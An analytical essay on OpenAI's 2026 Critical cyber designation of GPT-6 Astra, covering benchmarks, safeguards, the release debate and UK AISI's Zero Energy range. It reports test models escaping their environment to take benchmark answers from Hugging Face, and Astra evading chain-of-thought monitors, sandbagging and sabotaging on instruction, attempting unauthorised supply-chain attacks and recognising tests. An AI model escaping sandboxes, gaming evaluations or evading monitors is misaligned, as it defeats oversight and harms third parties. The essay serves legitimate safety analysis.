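OpenAI's first Critical designation came a few weeks after models it was testing broke into Hugging Face. In July 2026 the company was running the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits. It had switched off the classifiers that normally stop dangerous cyber work to measure the models' maximum ability. The models got out of the test environment and took answers to the benchmark from Hugging Face's production database. According to OpenAI, all the evidence suggests that they were only trying to solve the benchmark.

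Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, was not involved in this. But OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but kept some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer. It restarted a large one on 28 August.

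The two-week pause was a response to an accident. In its framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but in July it had not yet concluded that any of its models might be Critical.

### Four weeks from suspicion to release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. Six weeks earlier, it had launched GPT-5.6 Sol as a High model.

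OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, thought this might be the first time a leading laboratory had slowed down because of what its own AI could do.

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a different model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes it as a more permissive version of Sol for defenders whose legitimate requests other models often refused. At the same time, OpenAI split its trusted access programme, Daybreak, into two tiers called Blue and Red (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

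OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it to the public as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It withheld the most advanced cyber functions, which went first to a small group of testers and were to reach Daybreak Blue members later.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test of 41 known flaws. In the spring, Mythos Preview had exploited 21 of them to run code of its choice. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI did not rely on Astra's perfect score, because exploits for older flaws might have been in its training data. It built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

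*GPT-6 Astra*, by noze, reports that Astra scored 39% on the new set. That would be 7.8 flaws out of 20, so the figure must be an average over repeated attempts or include partial credit. Memorised exploits may explain part of the drop from 100%, or the newer flaws may be harder. But Astra did much better than Sol on the new set, so memorisation can't explain all of its improvement. During this test Astra also found two zero-days and used them in an exploit, although the task was only to exploit known flaws.

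The assessments led by human experts came closer to the framework's definition of Critical. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a web page. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

Irregular, an outside tester, also measured a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, a test that uses real systems, while Sol solved 34. In February, Irregular had found no clear jump for GPT-5.3-Codex in its tests.

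The published evidence still falls somewhat short of the definition. The framework's first route to Critical requires working zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI described results for only one browser and one operating system. The framework also requires that this be done "without human intervention". OpenAI announced that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which would allow an expert to choose the target, supply tools and step in occasionally. OpenAI may have withheld stronger evidence because details of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

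### How the decision differed from February's

On 5 February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because the model had passed three tests and the company could not rule the capability out. On 1 September, it said it believed Astra met the Critical threshold, and it could point to attacks the model had built as evidence.

The second kind of evidence is much more informative. Suppose, as in the earlier example about High, that a company starts with a 20% belief that its model has reached the threshold. A model that has reached it would build a full attack on a hardened browser 90% of the time, and a model that hasn't would do so 5% of the time. If the model succeeds, the probability that it has reached the threshold rises to

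(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 82%

In the February example, passing the tests raised the figure only to 37%. These numbers are invented, but the reason they differ is real: weak models can often pass a benchmark but seldom break a hardened browser.

OpenAI also separated two decisions it had made together in February. It began taking precautions when it could no longer rule out the capability, and made the designation 25 days later, after collecting more evidence. If it had applied February's standard, it would have designated Astra Critical on 7 August. A forecaster who predicted the date of the first Critical model could therefore be wrong by nearly a month because the company changed its procedure.

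OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accepts that the framework required safeguards against the model itself, even for internal use, because of Astra's cyber ability and its ability to act autonomously. Whether the framework required such safeguards had been disputed in February, but it was not disputed for Astra. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of the model, made new alignment tests a condition of internal use, and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task.

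### OpenAI's case for releasing the model

The framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI concluded that Astra's did. The company was concerned that people might misuse the model and that the model might attack systems without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get past refusals of cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers add a second barrier to misuse, and Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky.

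To prevent unauthorised attacks, OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and stops tasks that look dangerous. OpenAI also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a test based on the Hugging Face incident. In this test, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to do this 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

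OpenAI acknowledged that these measures would interfere with legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. It accepted this because it thinks defenders need such models before attackers have them. OpenAI also concluded from tests after the Hugging Face incident that its normal production safeguards would have prevented the break-in. That supports releasing models with safeguards on, but it is less reassuring about development, where OpenAI had deliberately turned them off to measure the models' capabilities.

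A refusal rate of 91.5% is not strong protection by itself. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten jailbreaks would have a 59% chance of at least one success. If the classifiers then blocked nine in ten of those successes, the attacker's chance would fall to 8% over ten attempts, but it would be 57% over a hundred. OpenAI's case therefore depends on noticing persistent attackers and cutting them off before they make many attempts.

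### The case against

Some of the best evidence against the release came from OpenAI's own *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day. In it, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Much of the monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in evaluations without being noticed, it succeeded. When asked to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI says that it had instructed the model to do these things, and that in ordinary tests Astra broke security rules less often than Sol.

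Later in September, AISI reported a result that is hard to reconcile with this. In its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach victims through software they rely on. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* contrasts such independent findings with OpenAI's description of Astra as a model that respects the boundaries of its task.

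Both results could be right, because the tests differed. OpenAI's test closely resembled an incident the company already knew about, and a model can stop making one kind of mistake without becoming more careful in general. OpenAI had revised the system card six days after the release to explain how this test related to Astra's training. It added that a model with no failures in a test is not necessarily reliable elsewhere.

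Constantin had already raised the concern in August that OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, once into Hugging Face, and that a nearly Critical model would make the next escape more dangerous. These escapes happened with safeguards deliberately lowered, so they are weak evidence about the public version of Astra. They are more relevant to whether OpenAI could safely go on developing a stronger model when it had just lost control of weaker ones.

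Another objection is that OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, so it can't distinguish Critical models from one another or from a much more dangerous successor. OpenAI released a model two days after designating it Critical, and by the end of November it had given the same designation to GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. The EU's code requires a company whose model reaches the top tier to add a higher one.

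The designation led OpenAI to delay work, restrict access and pay for a lot of extra monitoring. Its framework had also always allowed safeguards to make a dangerous model acceptable. The weakest part of OpenAI's case is that it had not said in advance what safeguards a Critical model would need. It worked out most of the standard in the weeks before the release, then judged that Astra met it. Outsiders can see that the company took precautions, but they have no earlier commitment against which to check whether those precautions were enough.

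### GPT-6 Cyber and the byproduct question

On 5 November OpenAI introduced a version of Astra for security work. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws and confirm they are real, while staying within limits set by the researcher using it. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a few approved customers, all members of Daybreak Red, could use it at first.

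Comparing GPT-6 Cyber with the general model should help show how much cyber ability comes from special training and how much from general improvement. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, and noze reports that the general model had scored 42.4% in September. On the face of it, security training added only about six points, and Astra already had nearly all of the ability without it.

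The setups probably don't match, though. The table shows how the reported scores have changed.

| Reported | Model | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring, in the benchmark's own paper | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% |
| June | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| November | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |

The first figure comes from *ExploitGym*, in which GPT-5.5 produced working exploits for 120 of the 898 flaws. The June score is in Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, and the November scores are in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). In August, as Penligent notes, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym than GPT-5.5-Cyber, but GPT-5.6-Cyber's November score was seven points lower than GPT-5.5-Cyber's June score. OpenAI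 must have changed something about the test in between, such as the selection of tasks, the number of attempts or the token budget.

If OpenAI tested Astra in September with the November setup, security training added six points. If it used the June setup, Astra's score has to be adjusted for the change in setup. GPT-5.6-Cyber would have scored more than 39.5% in June and scored 32.1% in November, a relative drop of more than 18%. The same drop would lower Astra's score to about 34%, and security training would then have added 14 points or more. The effect of security training could therefore be small or substantial.

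With either setup, Astra, the general model of September, did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber, the specialised model of June. With the June setup, Astra scored 42.4% and GPT-5.5-Cyber 39.5%. With the November setup, GPT-5.5-Cyber would have scored below 32.1%, so Astra's lead would be larger. A few months of progress in OpenAI's general models raised scores on this test more than specialised training had in the spring.

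The ability may still not be a byproduct of general improvement, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find software flaws in February and may have included similar training in Astra. The specialised models' higher scores may also partly reflect fewer refusals rather than greater skill, and GPT-5.6-Cyber did not beat the ordinary Sol at everything.

OpenAI's most striking figure for GPT-6 Cyber has a similar problem. The model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote them for 166. This time the two models used the same research software, but GPT-6 Cyber is a generation newer and also specially trained. OpenAI could separate the effects of these two differences by publishing the ordinary Astra's result with that software.

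The model's work on Firefox was easier for outsiders to judge. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated highly severe. Mythos Preview and other models had already searched Firefox heavily in the spring, so either those searches missed some serious flaws or new ones had entered the code since.

### High for AI self-improvement

In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and designated both Critical for cyber and High for biology. It also designated Astra High for AI self-improvement, the level at which a model helps a researcher as much as a capable engineer would. Sol did not reach that level, and OpenAI had found in the summer that none of its GPT-5.6 models did either.

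OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model meeting this threshold that it has deployed externally, which leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier. The difference matters for self-improvement because a model can speed up AI research without being used outside the company.

The designation also affects forecasts in other areas. Most of the trend lines for cyber ability extend a rate of progress that human researchers achieved. If models now do a useful share of that research, progress could speed up without any increase in computing power. Whitfill and colleagues had deliberately left this possibility out of their model of time horizons.

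Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave OpenAI credit for making the designation openly but doubted that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most". He pointed out that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI had also found both new models easier to jailbreak in some respects and had to adjust what they refuse, so the safeguards that justified releasing one Critical model had not automatically carried over to the next.

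Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, as OpenAI found again with GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes every measurement of their behaviour and capabilities less reliable. Mowshowitz worried that this might have affected the biology results, where scores on the tests for High fell slightly. He doubted that the models were Critical in biology but was not certain. Underperformance would mainly affect ratings like this one, where the company infers that a capability is absent. It can't cast doubt on Astra's cyber designation, which rests on successful attacks.

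### The UK test that fell on first use

On 1 December the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the range has strong security controls, and its designers planted no route for an attacker to find. The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The table gives the results reported in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

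| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | None | All 11 that finished | All 12 |
| Median time | | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive. He did not say how long, so the size of the forecasting error is unknown. But the range was too hard for OpenAI's best public model of the summer and too easy for the one released in September. The strongest models now differ on it only in speed and cost.

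Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which is still very high. The GPT-6 Astra result is a little less certain because it excludes unfinished runs, some of which might have been failures.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A security team would have a long time to notice an attacker who spent 15 hours inside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The results therefore don't mean that a member of the public could use the model to break into a well-run company.

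The results are good evidence about the designation, however. OpenAI's published case had concerned exploits, the first of the framework's two routes to Critical. Zero Energy is much closer to a test of the second, in which a model devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets. For the first time in its ranges, AISI saw models form hypotheses, run experiments and build or repair their own tools. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical.

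The results do not yet cover Google's or Anthropic's models, which the institute has yet to test on the range. The companies' own ratings would not replace these tests, because Google defines its single cyber level by the additional harm it expects, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April without placing it at any cyber threshold. Without waiting for a comparison, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess immediately how well they could withstand an attack.
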